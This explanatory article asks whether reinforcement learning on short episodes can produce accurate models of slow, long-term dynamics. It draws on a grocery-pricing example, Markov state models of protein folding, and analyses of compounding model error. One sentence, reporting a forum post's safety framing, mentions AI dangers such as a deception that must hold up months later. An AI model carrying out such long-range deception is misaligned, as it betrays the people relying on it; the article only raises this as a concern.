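# Can reinforcement learning on short episodes produce accurate models of long-term dynamics?

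## What does the question ask?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect reward. At each step, the agent uses a rule, called its policy, to choose an action based on the environment's current state. The environment then returns a new state and a number, the reward. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward.

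Engineers usually divide training into episodes. An episode is a bounded run of interaction, after which somebody resets the environment, for example by starting a new game of chess or standing a robot back on its feet, or cuts the record. Its length, L, is the number of steps or the clock time it covers, and may be anything from seconds to hours. Firms' reputations, chronic illnesses and political movements take months or years to change. Can an agent learn how the world changes over such long spans if all of its experience comes in short episodes?

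In a hypothetical example, a program sets the prices in a small grocery that opens ten hours a day, every day of the year. Each step lasts a minute and each training episode lasts an hour, so L is 60 steps. The program's actions are the prices it sets, and its reward at each step is that minute's profit. The training procedure treats each hour as a separate record, unconnected to the hour before.

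The state of the shop includes the stock on the shelves, which changes visibly within the hour as customers buy loaves. It also includes the customers' goodwill, meaning their readiness to come back, which no sensor measures. The agent therefore sees only part of the state, a situation usually called partial observability. Goodwill responds to prices too, but slowly. If steady overcharging halves it in 180 days, or 1,800 opening hours, it falls by about 0.04% in any single hour. If the shop makes 30 sales an hour and sales are proportional to goodwill, that drop loses the shop roughly a hundredth of a sale within a one-hour episode, while chance alone moves the count by five or six from one hour to the next.

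So goodwill stays almost constant within an hour-long episode, although it may differ quite a lot between an episode in March and one in October.

How much later rewards matter to the agent depends on a number between 0 and 1, the discount factor, usually written γ. The quantity that training tries to increase is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. Each further step of delay multiplies the weight of a reward by γ. With γ = 0.99 and steps of a minute, a pound of profit 100 minutes from now counts for about 37 pence, and a pound at the same time tomorrow (600 opening minutes away) for about a quarter of a penny. For profit 180 days off to keep even half its weight, γ would have to be about 0.9999936. A discount factor that sounds patient can be very impatient once the steps are short.

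### Agents with a model and agents without one

A world model is anything in an agent that predicts how the environment will change, given its state and the agent's actions. The simplest kind is a one-step model, which predicts only the next state. To look further ahead, the agent feeds the prediction back in as if it were an observation, gets a prediction for the step after, and repeats. This is a rollout. Sixty applications of a one-minute model give a forecast for an hour, and nothing in the procedure stops anyone from going on to sixty thousand. (Whether the result is worth anything is another matter. Planning strings a model's predictions together, and even minor errors can compound until the model is useless, as Talvitie warned in *Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*.)

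*On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* distinguishes two ways an agent can use such forecasts to plan: decision-time planning and background planning. In decision-time planning, the agent uses the model each time it chooses an action. Each minute, the shop's program would run several sequences of prices through the model and post the first price of the sequence with the highest forecast profit. In background planning, the agent uses the model to improve its policy. The program might simulate hours of trade overnight, then apply the resulting policy during the day. An agent can also do both.

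Other agents have no explicit model. They learn directly from rewards which prices have worked well in which situations, and an engineer could not read the expected stock at noon from any of their components. The network may still contain something that works like a forecast, spread over its many numbers, since a policy that prices bread well at eleven has to reflect in some way how much bread will be left at noon. But such a forecast is hard to find and harder to check. The question about long-run accuracy is clearest for agents with an explicit model, because one can compare their predictions with what happened.

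### Three lengths

Three different lengths come up in this discussion, and people slide from one to another without noticing.

The episode length L is a property of the training data, and the shop's records are an hour long. The span over which the model is accurate depends on both the model and the world, and nobody can set it by hand. It can also differ between variables. The same model may predict stock well a week ahead but be useless for predicting goodwill a season ahead. The planning horizon is how far ahead the agent looks when it chooses an action. In an agent with an explicit planner, this is often a setting that an engineer can easily change.

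Suppose the shop's engineer keeps the model learned from one-hour episodes but has the planner look a full year ahead, 219,000 steps, with a discount factor close enough to 1 for the distant steps to matter. This may work tolerably well for stock, given a schedule of deliveries, because a year's stock movements are made up of minute-by-minute movements, and the episodes contain many of those. But goodwill never visibly changed in the records, so the model most likely carries it forward unchanged. If the shop sells 30 items an hour at the high price today, the model still forecasts 30 an hour in twelve months. The true figure would be about seven, because goodwill would have halved twice. The planner overcharges because the model forecasts no loss of sales from high prices.

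In the reverse case, the engineer fits a model to five unbroken years of the shop's history, so it correctly predicts the decline in goodwill, but the planner compares prices by profit over the next 60 minutes. The planner still overcharges, because the decline loses the shop only a hundredth of a sale within that hour.

A program that sets prices may ignore a slow process because its model lacks the process or because its planner doesn't look far enough ahead to reach it. The prices are the same in both cases, so an observer could not tell from behaviour alone which fault the program has. The two faults need completely different repairs, which is a practical reason to distinguish episode length from planning horizon.

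How far to run a model depends on technical trade-offs as well as on how far ahead anyone wants to predict. A longer rollout may reduce the bias in the agent's estimate of future reward, but it may also make the signal that improves the policy noisier, because the calculation passes back through more steps. *Double Horizon Model-Based Policy Optimization* (2025) addresses this conflict by using a long rollout to generate the states that the current policy would lead to and a short one to work out how the policy should change. Neither length has to match the length of the episodes in the data, and neither is a measure of how far ahead the model can be trusted.

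### Knowledge of the long run and goals about it

An agent can know what will happen in a year without having a goal about it, or have the goal without the knowledge. The program with the five-year model and the one-hour planner is an example of the first case. The second case includes the program with the one-hour model and the one-year planner, which has the goal in the sense that next year's profit counts in its choices, but doesn't know enough to pursue that profit well.

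Separating an agent's goals from its knowledge matters because short episodes affect them differently. If training rewards only this hour's profit, that is a fairly direct reason to expect a policy that aims at this hour's profit. But the agent may still learn about next year, because some facts about next year may help it earn more this hour. The question here is whether training on short episodes can produce an accurate model of slow change, whatever the agent then uses it for.

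### The scale problem

The question comes, in roughly this form, from *The Scale Problem in AI* (2022), a post by tailcalled on LessWrong, a web forum about AI and reasoning. In the usual way of training a world model, as tailcalled described it, engineers capture episodes of some fixed length L from the world. They then adjust the model by gradient descent, which changes its internal numbers in small steps to reduce its prediction errors on those episodes. Such a model, tailcalled wrote, will have a hard time becoming accurate on scales longer than L. Fifteen-second episodes might teach it how objects knock into each other, but probably not how people organise in long-term politics.

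In the shop example, training penalizes only errors within a single hour, such as predicting 14 loaves at minute 47 when there were 12. It never compares a prediction for next March with what happens next March. If the model does turn out to be right about next March, it will be because the adjustments that made it accurate over minutes also happened to make it accurate over months.

Short episodes can sometimes produce accurate models of long-term dynamics, as the post acknowledges. tailcalled argued that if the agent can observe the whole state, the dynamics extrapolate straightforwardly beyond the span anyone has observed. Long processes can also consist of short ones joined end to end. A train journey takes hours, but a few seconds are enough to show what a passenger needs to understand about it, which is that people in a moving vehicle move with it. However, a footnote adds that even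 in basic physics, some effects may be negligible over L and important over much longer spans. The shop's hundredth of a sale is one such effect.

The post treats this as an AI safety question. Cooperation and freedom play out over long periods, and tailcalled wanted AI systems to be able to understand them. Many of the dangers that worry people also seem to require long-range planning, such as a deception that has to hold up months later. The obvious remedy is longer episodes, but a ten-year episode takes ten years to record. Even so, tailcalled expected the workable timescale to lengthen gradually, perhaps quickly at first, because waiting for data did not yet seem to be limiting progress.

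A commenter on the post disputed its central claim, writing, "I think even short episodes encourage accurate long-term dynamics models." The commenter argued that pictures are in effect episodes of length zero, yet much about humanity's long-range dynamics can be inferred from them. On this view, a short-lived agent is limited by its planning rather than its model, and planning is easy to extend. If the agent has a setting for its planning horizon, raising it would let the agent use its accurate model to plan further ahead.

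The point about the setting is correct if the model is already accurate, but that was in dispute. tailcalled agreed that the timescales of the model and the planner are mostly independent, though making them roughly proportional probably gives the best return. The objection therefore depends on the last sentence, which tailcalled identified as perhaps the key point of disagreement. tailcalled replied that short episodes do encourage accurate long-term models of factors that the agent can observe varying enough within the episode, but not of factors that are hidden or hardly vary.

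That reply requires that a quantity be recorded and that it vary enough during the hour, and a quantity can meet one condition without meeting the other. Stock meets both, while goodwill meets neither. The program can read the shop's rent, but the rent never changes during an hour, so the records contain no rent rises and no information about what causes them. The mood of the people in the queue does change during the hour, perhaps a lot, but no instrument records it. The exchange also never settled how much variation would be enough.

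The two positions then moved closer. The commenter reasoned step by step that an agent with fifteen minutes to act would come to need an understanding of jobs and families, and tailcalled asked how it could answer the "why" questions along the way. The commenter suggested that it could perhaps read what people have written, and tailcalled agreed that text tends to contain exactly the information that is otherwise hidden. By the end, the commenter was claiming that there is some incentive to learn long-term dynamics, that an agent would have to be very capable before acting on it, and that longer episodes are "merely very useful" rather than necessary. tailcalled was no longer sure that they disagreed. Their remaining difference was one of degree, and neither had proposed an experiment to measure it.

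Other commenters discussed a related question, whether agents perform worse on longer tasks. One doubted that they must, because an agent with a week can recover from mistakes, try things until one works, or pay somebody else to do the job. Another answered that a longer task leaves more room for rare events, such as a recession, which short training episodes would seldom contain. Both points are about performance, which is weak evidence of a model's accuracy. A program that runs a shop may keep it in business for years by cutting prices whenever sales drop, without a model of why customers leave.

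## When do short observations determine long-run behaviour?

An agent can work out long-run behaviour from single steps if it records the whole state, the rules of its world stay the same, and its episodes together include every kind of step that matters. This relies on the Markov property, meaning that the present state contains everything in the past that helps predict the future. A chess position nearly has this property, though a player also needs to know about castling rights and repeated positions. The grocery's sales records lack it because sales depend on goodwill, which depends on months of past prices.

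Take a system that has the Markov property and a finite number of states. Let Pᵢⱼ be the probability that a system now in state i will be in state j one step later, and arrange these numbers in a square table, P. To get from i to j in two steps, the system has to pass through some state k, and how it reached k makes no difference to what it does next. The two-step probability is therefore the sum of Pᵢₖ × Pₖⱼ over every possible k, which is the rule for multiplying the table P by itself. The same argument works for three steps, or three thousand:

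probabilities over t steps = Pᵗ

Nobody has to observe anything longer than a single step.

Suppose a system has two states, A and B, and switches with probability 0.01 at each step. The probability of finding it in its starting state after t steps is

½ + ½ × 0.98ᵗ

which is 95% after five steps, 68% after fifty and 51% after two hundred. The starting state's advantage shrinks by 2% a step. The relaxation time, meaning the time a system takes to lose most of its memory of where it started, is −1/ln(0.98), or about 50 steps. By then the advantage is down to 37% of its original size.

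Suppose an engineer records 10,000 episodes of five steps each, half starting in A and half in B. The full set holds 50,000 steps and about 500 switches, which is enough to estimate the switching probability as 0.01, give or take 0.0004. That puts the relaxation time between about 47 and 52 steps, roughly ten times the length of an episode. The estimate depends on having many episodes. About 95% of them contain no switch, so someone who watched only a handful would probably conclude that the system never changes.

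Short episodes don't reduce the amount of data needed. A single run of 50,000 steps would give about the same precision as short episodes totalling 50,000 steps. With only a hundred five-step episodes, containing five switches in total, the estimated relaxation time could easily be off by half. The advantage of short episodes is that many machines can record them at once.

An agent that acts needs a separate table for each action, because a high price and a low price lead to different next states. Its episodes have to cover the combinations of state and action that it will meet later. The transition rules also have to stay the same. If the switching probability falls to 0.002 after the engineer has finished recording, the relaxation time rises to about 250 steps, and the old episodes contain no evidence of the change.

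### Long events made of short ones

*The Scale Problem in AI* gives the example of a train journey, which can be long and still be predictable from short observations. The train's position an hour from now can be predicted by starting from its current position and speed and working forward one second at a time. However, the post's footnote about effects too small to matter within an episode also applies to trains.

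Suppose the train has a diesel tank that lasts 20 hours, and the episodes last 15 seconds. One episode uses about 0.02% of the tank. A gauge that shows whole percentage points changes once every 12 minutes, so it doesn't change in 47 out of 48 episodes. But 10,000 episodes starting at random moments would include about 200 one-point drops, enough to estimate the rate of fuel use to within about 7%. A model trained on these episodes could predict fairly well when the tank will run dry.

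So a small effect can still be learned. The fuel example works because the gauge measures the fuel directly and nothing else affects the reading. With random noise, the number of episodes needed grows with the square of the ratio of noise to effect. That ratio is roughly 550 for the sales the grocery loses within an hour by overcharging, so the loss would begin to be distinguishable from chance only after at least 300,000 one-hour episodes, or more than eighty years of trading.

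In the fuel example, the data won't show a train stopping for lack of fuel unless some episodes include an empty tank. A model trained without such episodes could correctly predict the hour when the gauge reaches zero, yet predict that the train will continue at full speed afterwards.

### Protein folding from short simulations

Chemists who simulate proteins have faced this problem for decades. A protein is a chain of small units, called residues, that folds into a particular shape. A molecular dynamics simulation computes the motion of its atoms in steps of about two femtoseconds (millionths of a nanosecond), so simulating a protein that takes four microseconds to fold requires about two billion steps. Many research groups can run simulations of only tens or hundreds of nanoseconds, but they can run a lot of them.

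One approach is to start thousands of short runs and count the few that happen to fold. If folding is a single random event with a constant chance per step, this is the same as the two-state example, and the count gives the rate. Paci, Cavalli and colleagues (2003) tested this on a 20-residue molecule small enough for them to simulate its long-run behaviour directly. Runs longer than about a hundredth of the folding time gave the correct rate. But they also pointed out that folding is not a single step. A molecule may have to go through some early stages first, so the runs that fold quickly may take unusual routes.

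A Markov state model allows for those stages. Researchers divide the protein's possible shapes into groups, often hundreds or thousands of them, and count how often the simulations move from each group to each other group within a fixed interval, the lag time τ. These counts give a table T(τ), which is used as P. Raising it to the nth power gives a forecast for a time nτ, which may be far longer than any of the runs.

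The positions and velocities of all a protein's atoms may together have the Markov property, but the group of shapes it belongs to usually doesn't, because where the protein sits within the group affects where it goes next. *Markov state models revisited* (Aristoff, Webber and Zuckerman, 2026) illustrates this with a walker on a row of eight positions. At each step the walker stays put, moves left or moves right, each with probability 1/3, except that at either end it stays with probability 2/3. An observer sees only which of four pairs of neighbouring positions the walker is in.

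With unlimited data, the observer's one-step frequencies are exactly right. The walker leaves a middle pair with probability 1/6 in each direction. But by the formula that Aristoff and colleagues give, the average time to get from the second position to the last pair is 60 steps for the real chain and 36 for the model built from pairs. A walker that has just entered a pair from the left is on its left-hand position, so it is more likely to return to the previous pair than to continue to the next one. The model treats both directions as equally likely, so its walker reaches the end too quickly.

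Some of the model's long-run predictions are correct, including that an undisturbed walker will spend a quarter of its time in each pair. Short observations can therefore determine one long-run property while leading the model to a wrong prediction about another.

### Choosing the lag time

The usual remedy is to count transitions over a longer lag time. If the observer compares the walker's current pair with its pair ten steps later, it matters much less which side of the pair the walker started on.

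There is a standard check on whether the lag is long enough. In a Markov model, each pattern of departure from the long-run average shrinks by a constant factor λ over each lag. (These factors are the eigenvalues of the table. In the two-state example, the factor is 0.98 for a lag of one step.) As Nüske, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Markov State Models from short non-Equilibrium Simulations*, set out, the factor corresponds to a relaxation time t through λ(τ) = exp(−τ/t), so

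t = −τ / ln λ(τ)

Researchers call t the implied timescale and calculate it from the same data at several lag times. If the grouped states have the Markov property, t doesn't depend on the lag. In the two-state example, t is about 50 steps whether the lag is one step or five.

For the eight-position chain, the true slowest relaxation time is 19.2 steps. An observer who sees only pairs would calculate the following values, even with unlimited data.

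| Lag time (steps) | Implied slowest timescale (steps) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9.7 |
| 2 | 14.3 |
| 5 | 16.7 |
| 10 | 17.9 |
| 20 | 18.5 |

At a lag of one step, the observer would underestimate the slow process by half. As the lag increases, the estimate rises and then levels off, and researchers look for this levelling off. According to Aristoff and colleagues, the lag should be much longer than the time the system takes to settle within each group, and much shorter than the time it then takes to leave. A lag that is too long skips faster events that may be of interest. Sometimes no single lag meets both requirements.

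An episode must be at least as long as the lag. When the agent sees only part of the state, the episode must therefore last longer than the hidden details take to stop mattering, but it can be shorter than the slow process. The walker's position within a pair stops mattering within several steps, so ten-step episodes can reveal a relaxation time of nearly twenty steps. In the grocery, the hidden detail is goodwill, which takes months to change, so no lag that fits inside an hour is long enough.

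Another option is to treat a stretch of recent history as the state, which is called delay embedding. An observer who remembers that the walker has just arrived from the left knows which side of the pair it is on. In *Long-timescale predictions from short-trajectory data*, Strahan, Antoszewski and colleagues (2020) found that delay embedding significantly improved their estimates when they recorded only a few variables. But the history has to fit inside the episode, so the method recovers only what can be inferred from the last few minutes of an hour-long record.

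Aristoff and colleagues argue that researchers have relied too heavily on long lags. They propose one table for the system in equilibrium and another for movement from a chosen start to a chosen finish. They show that these tables give exact values for some long-run quantities at any lag, even when the groups lack the Markov property. The proof assumes unlimited data, weighted so that the positions within each group occur in the right proportions. Short runs do not automatically produce those proportions, so the team recommends an algorithm that adjusts the weights of the runs until the proportions are right.

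### How well it works

In *Constructing the equilibrium ensemble of folding pathways from short off-equilibrium simulations* (2009), Noé, Schütte and colleagues applied the method to PinWW, a small protein fragment whose folding other researchers had measured in the laboratory. They ran 180 simulations of 115 nanoseconds each, 100 starting near the folded shape and 80 from various unfolded ones. They sorted the results into 1,734 groups and counted transitions at a lag of 2 nanoseconds. The protein did not go all the way from unfolded to folded in any single run.

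The model gave a slow relaxation time of 26 microseconds, more than two hundred times the length of a run, compared with 13.2 microseconds in the laboratory. That is impressive for simulations that never contained the event, but the estimate was imprecise, with an 80% confidence interval of 8 to 78 microseconds. At a lag of 2 nanoseconds, that interval corresponds to values of λ between about 0.99975 and 0.99997, so a tiny error in the short-range frequencies greatly changes the long-range estimate. The comparison with the laboratory also depends on how realistic the simulated forces were, so it can't establish how much of the factor of two came from joining short runs together.

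Noé and colleagues also checked the model against its own data by testing whether the table counted directly over a longer interval, T(nτ), matched the short-lag table multiplied by itself n times. This is a good test of the Markov property, but it only works for intervals shorter than the runs. Runs of 115 nanoseconds contain no pairs of observations 200 nanoseconds apart, let alone 26 microseconds. Beyond the length of the runs, the forecast depends on the assumption that no slow process has gone unrecorded.

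The choice of starting points can also bias a model. In the chain of pairs, if every episode began on the left-hand position of its pair, no walker would move to the pair on the right in its first step, and a model fitted to first steps would predict that walkers never do. Nüske and colleagues studied a milder version of this problem in a system with two wells. They started 90% of the runs in one well and 10% in the other, and the runs were shorter than the system's slowest relaxation time. With short lags, the standard method badly misjudged how much time the system spends in each well. The bias disappeared only as the lag approached the slowest relaxation time, which defeats the purpose of using short runs.

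When Nüske and colleagues divided the same landscape into five groups instead of two, the estimates converged much faster. They also derived a correction for the starting points that gave the right populations even at short lags. For an agent, a finer division corresponds to a better record of the state, which seems to help more here than a moderately longer episode.

Strahan and colleagues ran a larger test on trp-cage, a 20-residue artificial protein that folds in about 4 microseconds and unfolds in about 12. They applied a method related to Markov state models to 1,024 runs of 30 nanoseconds each. They estimated the probability that the protein, starting from a given shape, folds before it fully unfolds, and the routes it takes. Both estimates agreed well with published results. They described the protein only by 153 distances between parts of the chain, and included nothing about the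 surrounding water. This was enough because, as they put it, everything else settles down fast enough.

### Regimes that the data never visit

Strahan and colleagues began with 896 runs of the protein trp-cage from 64 starting shapes, but the resulting map was missing several of the protein's stable unfolded arrangements. They noticed the gaps because they had also mapped the protein with a separate sampling technique. Adding 128 runs from 64 new starting shapes brought the two maps into good agreement.

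This is a failure of coverage, the extent to which the episodes together visit all the states and transitions that matter. The failure can be partial. In the two-state example, if all 10,000 episodes started in A, only about a thousand of the 50,000 steps would begin in B, with about ten switches back to A. The engineer would know the rate of leaving A quite well but the rate of leaving B only roughly. If the true rate of leaving B were 0.001 instead of 0.01, the system would spend 91% of its time there in the long run rather than half, and the engineer would have to infer this from one or two recorded switches back to A.

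Coverage fails completely when a system has several stable regimes and the data come from only one. For example, a ball rolling with friction in a valley with two hollows comes to rest in one or the other, depending on where and how fast it starts. Each resting point is an attractor, and the starting positions and velocities that lead to it form its basin of attraction. A ball that starts in the left-hand basin never enters the right-hand one, so longer episodes would add no data about the right-hand basin.

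Göring, Hess and colleagues (2024) studied this case in *Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, using the Duffing system, a standard example that behaves much like the ball. They trained three common kinds of machine-learning model, 50 times each, on four trajectories from one basin. The models reproduced that basin but not the other. More data from the first basin made no difference, but the models quickly learned the whole system when given data from both.

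They also proved that the problem extends beyond those three models. For a flexible class of models with no built-in assumptions about the equations, the data cannot rule out infinitely many candidates that fit the visited basin perfectly but are wrong elsewhere by at least some fixed amount.

In another experiment, Göring and colleagues took models that already reproduced both basins and continued training them on only one. Errors in the omitted basin rose about twentyfold, while errors in the other hardly changed. So a model may stop representing a regime accurately if later training data leave it out. This matters for an agent that keeps learning from whatever states its current policy visits.

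Prior knowledge can make up for missing data. Göring and colleagues proved that when a method builds its equations from a list of candidate terms that includes the right ones, a single trajectory from one basin is usually enough to recover the whole system. The exceptions are trajectories that happen to satisfy a simpler equation. If the list leaves out a necessary term, such as the Duffing system's cubic term, the fitted equations may be right only near the data, and no list for a brain or a climate is known to be complete.

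In *Learning Beyond Experience*, Norton, Zhang and Girvan (2025) trained a reservoir computer on ten trajectories from one basin of the Duffing system. A reservoir computer feeds its input into a large fixed network with random connections, and only the final layer, which reads the network's output, is trained. The model had no built-in information about the system's equations. Given ten observations from a new starting point, it predicted motion in both basins, including the position of a resting point absent from its training data.

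This doesn't contradict the proof by Göring and colleagues, which shows that data from one basin leave the other undetermined. A learning method still has to predict something for the other basin, and Norton and colleagues found one that does so correctly for this system and for a pendulum swinging over magnets. As they acknowledge, both systems are simple, with few variables and motion that always ends at rest. The Duffing system is also symmetrical, with resting points at about +3.16 and −3.16, so a method that happens to continue the pattern as a mirror image will put the second one in the right place. Political regimes and price wars are unlikely to be as simple or symmetrical.

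It is safer to record episodes that start in every regime, and a thousand short episodes can do this better than one long one. Strahan and colleagues studied a simulated molecule, which they could pull into almost any shape before letting it go. Researchers can't set up a town this way, so they can only record an hour-long episode that starts in the third year of a price war if the town has already been through the first two years.

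## How do errors grow when a short-range model is run for a long time?

Raising the table P to a power gives exact long-run probabilities only if P is exact. A learned model always has small errors, and they build up over a rollout. Researchers call this compounding error.

Suppose a model's one-step predictions are off by at most ε, whatever state it starts from. After one step of a rollout, the forecast is off by at most ε. The next step adds a new error of up to ε. It also carries the old error forward, because even a perfect model gives the wrong answer from the wrong starting state. How much of the old error survives depends on the system. Let c be the largest factor by which one step can stretch the distance between two states (mathematicians call it the Lipschitz constant). Then

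error after n + 1 steps ≤ ε + c × (error after n steps)

Li, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Myopic World Models*, add these up to get

error after n steps ≤ ε × (1 + c + c² + … + cⁿ⁻¹)

With ε = 0.001, the largest possible errors are as follows.

| c | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.008 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 1.05 | 0.013 | 2.6 | about 3 × 10¹⁹ |

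The rows give worst cases, and real errors stop growing once the forecast is no better than a guess. The difference between the rows still matters in practice. When a ball is settling into the bottom of a hollow, c is below 1, so old errors fade and the forecast stays good however long it runs. On the ridge between two hollows, c is above 1, and an error of a millimetre can make the model predict the wrong hollow.

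The calculation assumes that ε holds in every state, which is optimistic. Training corrects the model only on states that occurred, but a rollout soon reaches states that the model generated. Talvitie found that models of video-game images easily produce images that the game could never show. The next prediction from such an image may be off by far more than ε.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the more an agent plans inside a flawed model, the more it may exploit the model's errors. Suppose the grocery's planner compares 1,000 price schedules that would all earn the same, and each forecast has an independent random error with a standard deviation of £100. The highest forecast will be about £320 too high.

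### From wrong predictions to wrong values

An agent usually needs a forecast in order to estimate a policy's value, meaning the total discounted reward it can expect from following that policy. A standard result, the simulation lemma, limits how wrong this estimate can be. Jiang (2024), in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, gives it in this form:

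error in value ≤ Vmax/(1 − γ) × (average one-step error)

Vmax is the largest possible value. The one-step error is the sum, over all possible next states, of the absolute difference between the model's probability and the true probability. The average covers the states and actions that the policy leads to in the real environment, and gives later ones less weight. The lemma also assumes that the agent has the correct reward for each state.

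With γ = 0.99, 1/(1 − γ) is 100, so with an average one-step error of 0.001, the value can be off by up to a tenth of Vmax. A slightly more careful calculation halves this limit, because any probability the model wrongly adds to one state is missing from another. With γ = 0.9999936, which gives half weight to the grocery's profit 180 days away, 1/(1 − γ) is about 156,000. Guaranteeing the same limit would require an average error of at most about 0.0000006 per minute.

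This limit grows only in proportion to 1/(1 − γ), roughly the number of steps that matter to the agent, whereas the worst case in the table above grows exponentially. The lemma avoids exponential growth because it measures the model's errors at states that actually occur, and because no single error can change the estimated value by more than Vmax. But its measure of accuracy is very strict. If a model predicts one definite position for a ball and the ball stops a millimetre away, the total absolute difference is 2, the maximum, because the model gave no probability to what happened.

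Jiang offers this as a possible reason why model errors compound so badly in practice even though the theory looks reassuring. Engineers commonly train a model to predict a single next state by reducing its squared distance from the real one. A small squared distance doesn't guarantee a small total absolute difference, so the lemma gives no useful limit. Squared distance is still a sensible target if value changes smoothly from state to state, so that an error of a millimetre hardly affects future reward. That is plausible for a robot arm moving through empty air, but false for the ball on the ridge.

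### Why slow processes suffer most

In the earlier example, a system switches between states A and B with the same small probability in each direction. If the true probability is 0.001 per step, the relaxation time is about 500 steps. If a model puts it at 0.002, the model's relaxation time is about 250 steps. After one step, a system that starts in A has a 99.9% chance of being in A, and the model predicts almost the same, 99.8%. After 250 steps, the true chance is 80% and the model predicts 68%.

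Correcting this error barely improves the training score. Suppose the score is the squared difference between the predicted probability of a switch and the outcome, counting a switch as 1 and no switch as 0. The wrong model's average error is then 0.001000 per step and the right model's is 0.000999. There is enough data to distinguish the two models, since 50,000 recorded steps would contain about 50 switches rather than the 100 the wrong model predicts. But correcting the model would improve the training score by only 0.1%, even though it would double the accuracy of the long forecast. In a network that also has to predict the stock, the queue and the tills, adjusting almost anything else will usually reduce the total error faster.

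Slower processes are more sensitive to model error. If a pattern shrinks to λ times its size each step and has a relaxation time of t steps, a small error δ in λ changes t by about t²δ, which is a fraction tδ of t. An error of 0.0001 in λ shifts a relaxation time of 10 steps by 0.1% and one of 500 steps by 5%. Under steady overcharging, the grocery's goodwill is multiplied by about 0.9999936 each minute. A model that used 1.0000036 would be off by one part in 100,000, but it would forecast that goodwill rises by nearly half in 180 days instead of halving.

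Such an error does not always fade with time. In the two-state system, a model that doubles both switching rates still predicts the correct long-run split, with half the time spent in each state. But if it doubles only the rate of leaving B, it predicts that the system will spend two-thirds of its time in A in the long run, instead of half.

Errors in value can be smaller. Suppose each step in A earns a reward of 1 and each step in B earns nothing, with γ = 0.99. Starting from A, the true value is 91.7 out of a possible 100, and the model with both rates doubled gives 85.8, a gap of 5.9. The simulation lemma gives only an upper bound on this gap, which is 20 here because the total absolute difference between the true and modeled transition probabilities is 0.002 at every step.

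### The one-step trap

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, named this problem in his 2024 essay *The One-Step Trap*. The trap is to think that an agent needs to learn only one-step predictions and can produce all longer ones by iterating them. Sutton granted that this works when the one-step predictions are perfect, but argued that otherwise their errors accumulate and the long predictions usually turn out poor. He also objected to the amount of computation, because when events are partly random, the number of possible futures grows exponentially with the length of the forecast.

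Sutton concedes that composing a one-step model into Pᵗ can be exact, but this requires a perfect table, a fully observed state and unchanging rules. Outside that case, how quickly predictions go wrong depends on the system. Where c is below 1, an imperfect one-step model can stay useful indefinitely. For slow processes, though, Sutton's warning seems right, since an error too small to notice in training can double or halve a relaxation time. *Towards a Simple Approach to Multi-step Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) also supports him, reporting that researchers can learn reasonable one-step models of Atari games, but that these are usually not very useful for rollouts of many steps.

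The objection about computation is weaker, at least for forecasting under a fixed policy. A two-state system has 2¹⁰²⁴ possible paths over 1,024 steps, yet squaring the table P ten times gives the exact forecast. If the table is too big to write down, an engineer can run the model 10,000 times and count the outcomes. The standard error of any probability estimated this way is at most half a percentage point, however long the runs are. The number of paths is a bigger problem when an agent has to choose between sequences of actions. Choosing between two prices every minute gives more than a billion billion possible sequences in an hour.

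### Predicting several steps at once

One way to avoid compounding errors is to predict the distant state directly. Sutton studied such models in 1995, for systems small enough to fit in a table. In *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model*, Asadi, Kim and colleagues (2019) trained a model to take a state and a sequence of actions and predict the state after the last action. The model makes no intermediate predictions, so it has none to feed back as input. They reported that it estimated values and chose actions better than a one-step model.

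The effect of a hundred actions is more complicated than the effect of one, so it is harder to learn. The difficulty also depends on whether training compares rewards or states. Jiang examined a popular method that runs a model through a recorded sequence of actions and scores it only on how well it predicts the rewards. He constructed two environments in which an agent turns left or right H times. They give identical rewards for every sequence except the one that turns right every time. With H = 20, random behaviour produces that sequence about once in a million attempts, so the method would hardly ever tell the two environments apart. Comparing predicted states would distinguish them after the first right turn.

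Whether direct prediction is worth using depends largely on whether the agent sees the whole state. *Learning With Imperfect Models* (Somalwar, Lee and Pappas, 2025) analyzes this for linear systems, in which each variable's next value is a fixed weighted sum of the current values, plus noise. It compares a one-step model with a direct model that learns separate weights for each distance ahead. *Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control* (Somalwar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) adds a compromise between the two, a one-step model whose training penalizes errors over a whole rollout.

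When the models have access to every variable, the plain one-step model is the most accurate. With plenty of data, all three errors shrink in proportion to the amount of data, but the one-step model's is the smallest and the direct model's the largest. The direct model has to estimate more numbers from the same record, and it doesn't use the fact that the same rule applies at every step. For a system with a single variable and no control inputs, the one-step model's advantage almost disappears as λ approaches 1, where the process is slow.

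When part of the state is hidden, the order reverses, and more data doesn't restore it. In one of the team's examples, a visible variable and a hidden one each lose 10% of their value every step, and the hidden one also pushes the visible one at each step. The model receives only a noisy reading of the visible variable. Because the hidden push persists for several steps, high readings tend to follow high readings, and the fitted one-step model predicts that the reading will shrink by only about 1% a step. Rolled out for fifty steps, that model predicts about 57% of the starting reading, while the best forecast from a single reading is about 3%.

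In the walk along eight positions, seeing only pairs made a slow process look too fast, but here the hidden variable makes decay look too slow. So the direction of the error doesn't help an engineer who doesn't already know what is missing.

Somalwar and colleagues found the same reversal in simulations of a nonlinear system. They also used the models to control a partly hidden linear system, planning 20 steps ahead, and in one case only the direct model kept it stable. All these models could use only the current reading. A one-step model with a memory might infer the hidden variable from recent readings and outperform the direct model again, if the episode is long enough to include the readings it needs.

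Direct prediction asks more of the episodes than a one-step model does. A one-step model can learn from pairs of consecutive states, but a model that predicts h steps ahead needs records of at least h steps, so it cannot be trained to look past the end of an episode. Somalwar and colleagues gave theirs unbroken records of up to 3,000 steps, for forecasts of 5 to 25. The grocery's longest possible jump is an hour. Forecasting a year would take a chain of 3,650 one-hour jumps instead of 219,000 one-minute steps, which reduces the opportunities for error but is still a rollout. (A Markov state model with a long lag time works the same way.)

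### Learning a long prediction from single steps

Bootstrapping produces long-range predictions from very short records. The learner predicts a discounted total over the whole future. After each step, it adjusts that prediction towards what it just observed plus γ times its prediction from the next state.

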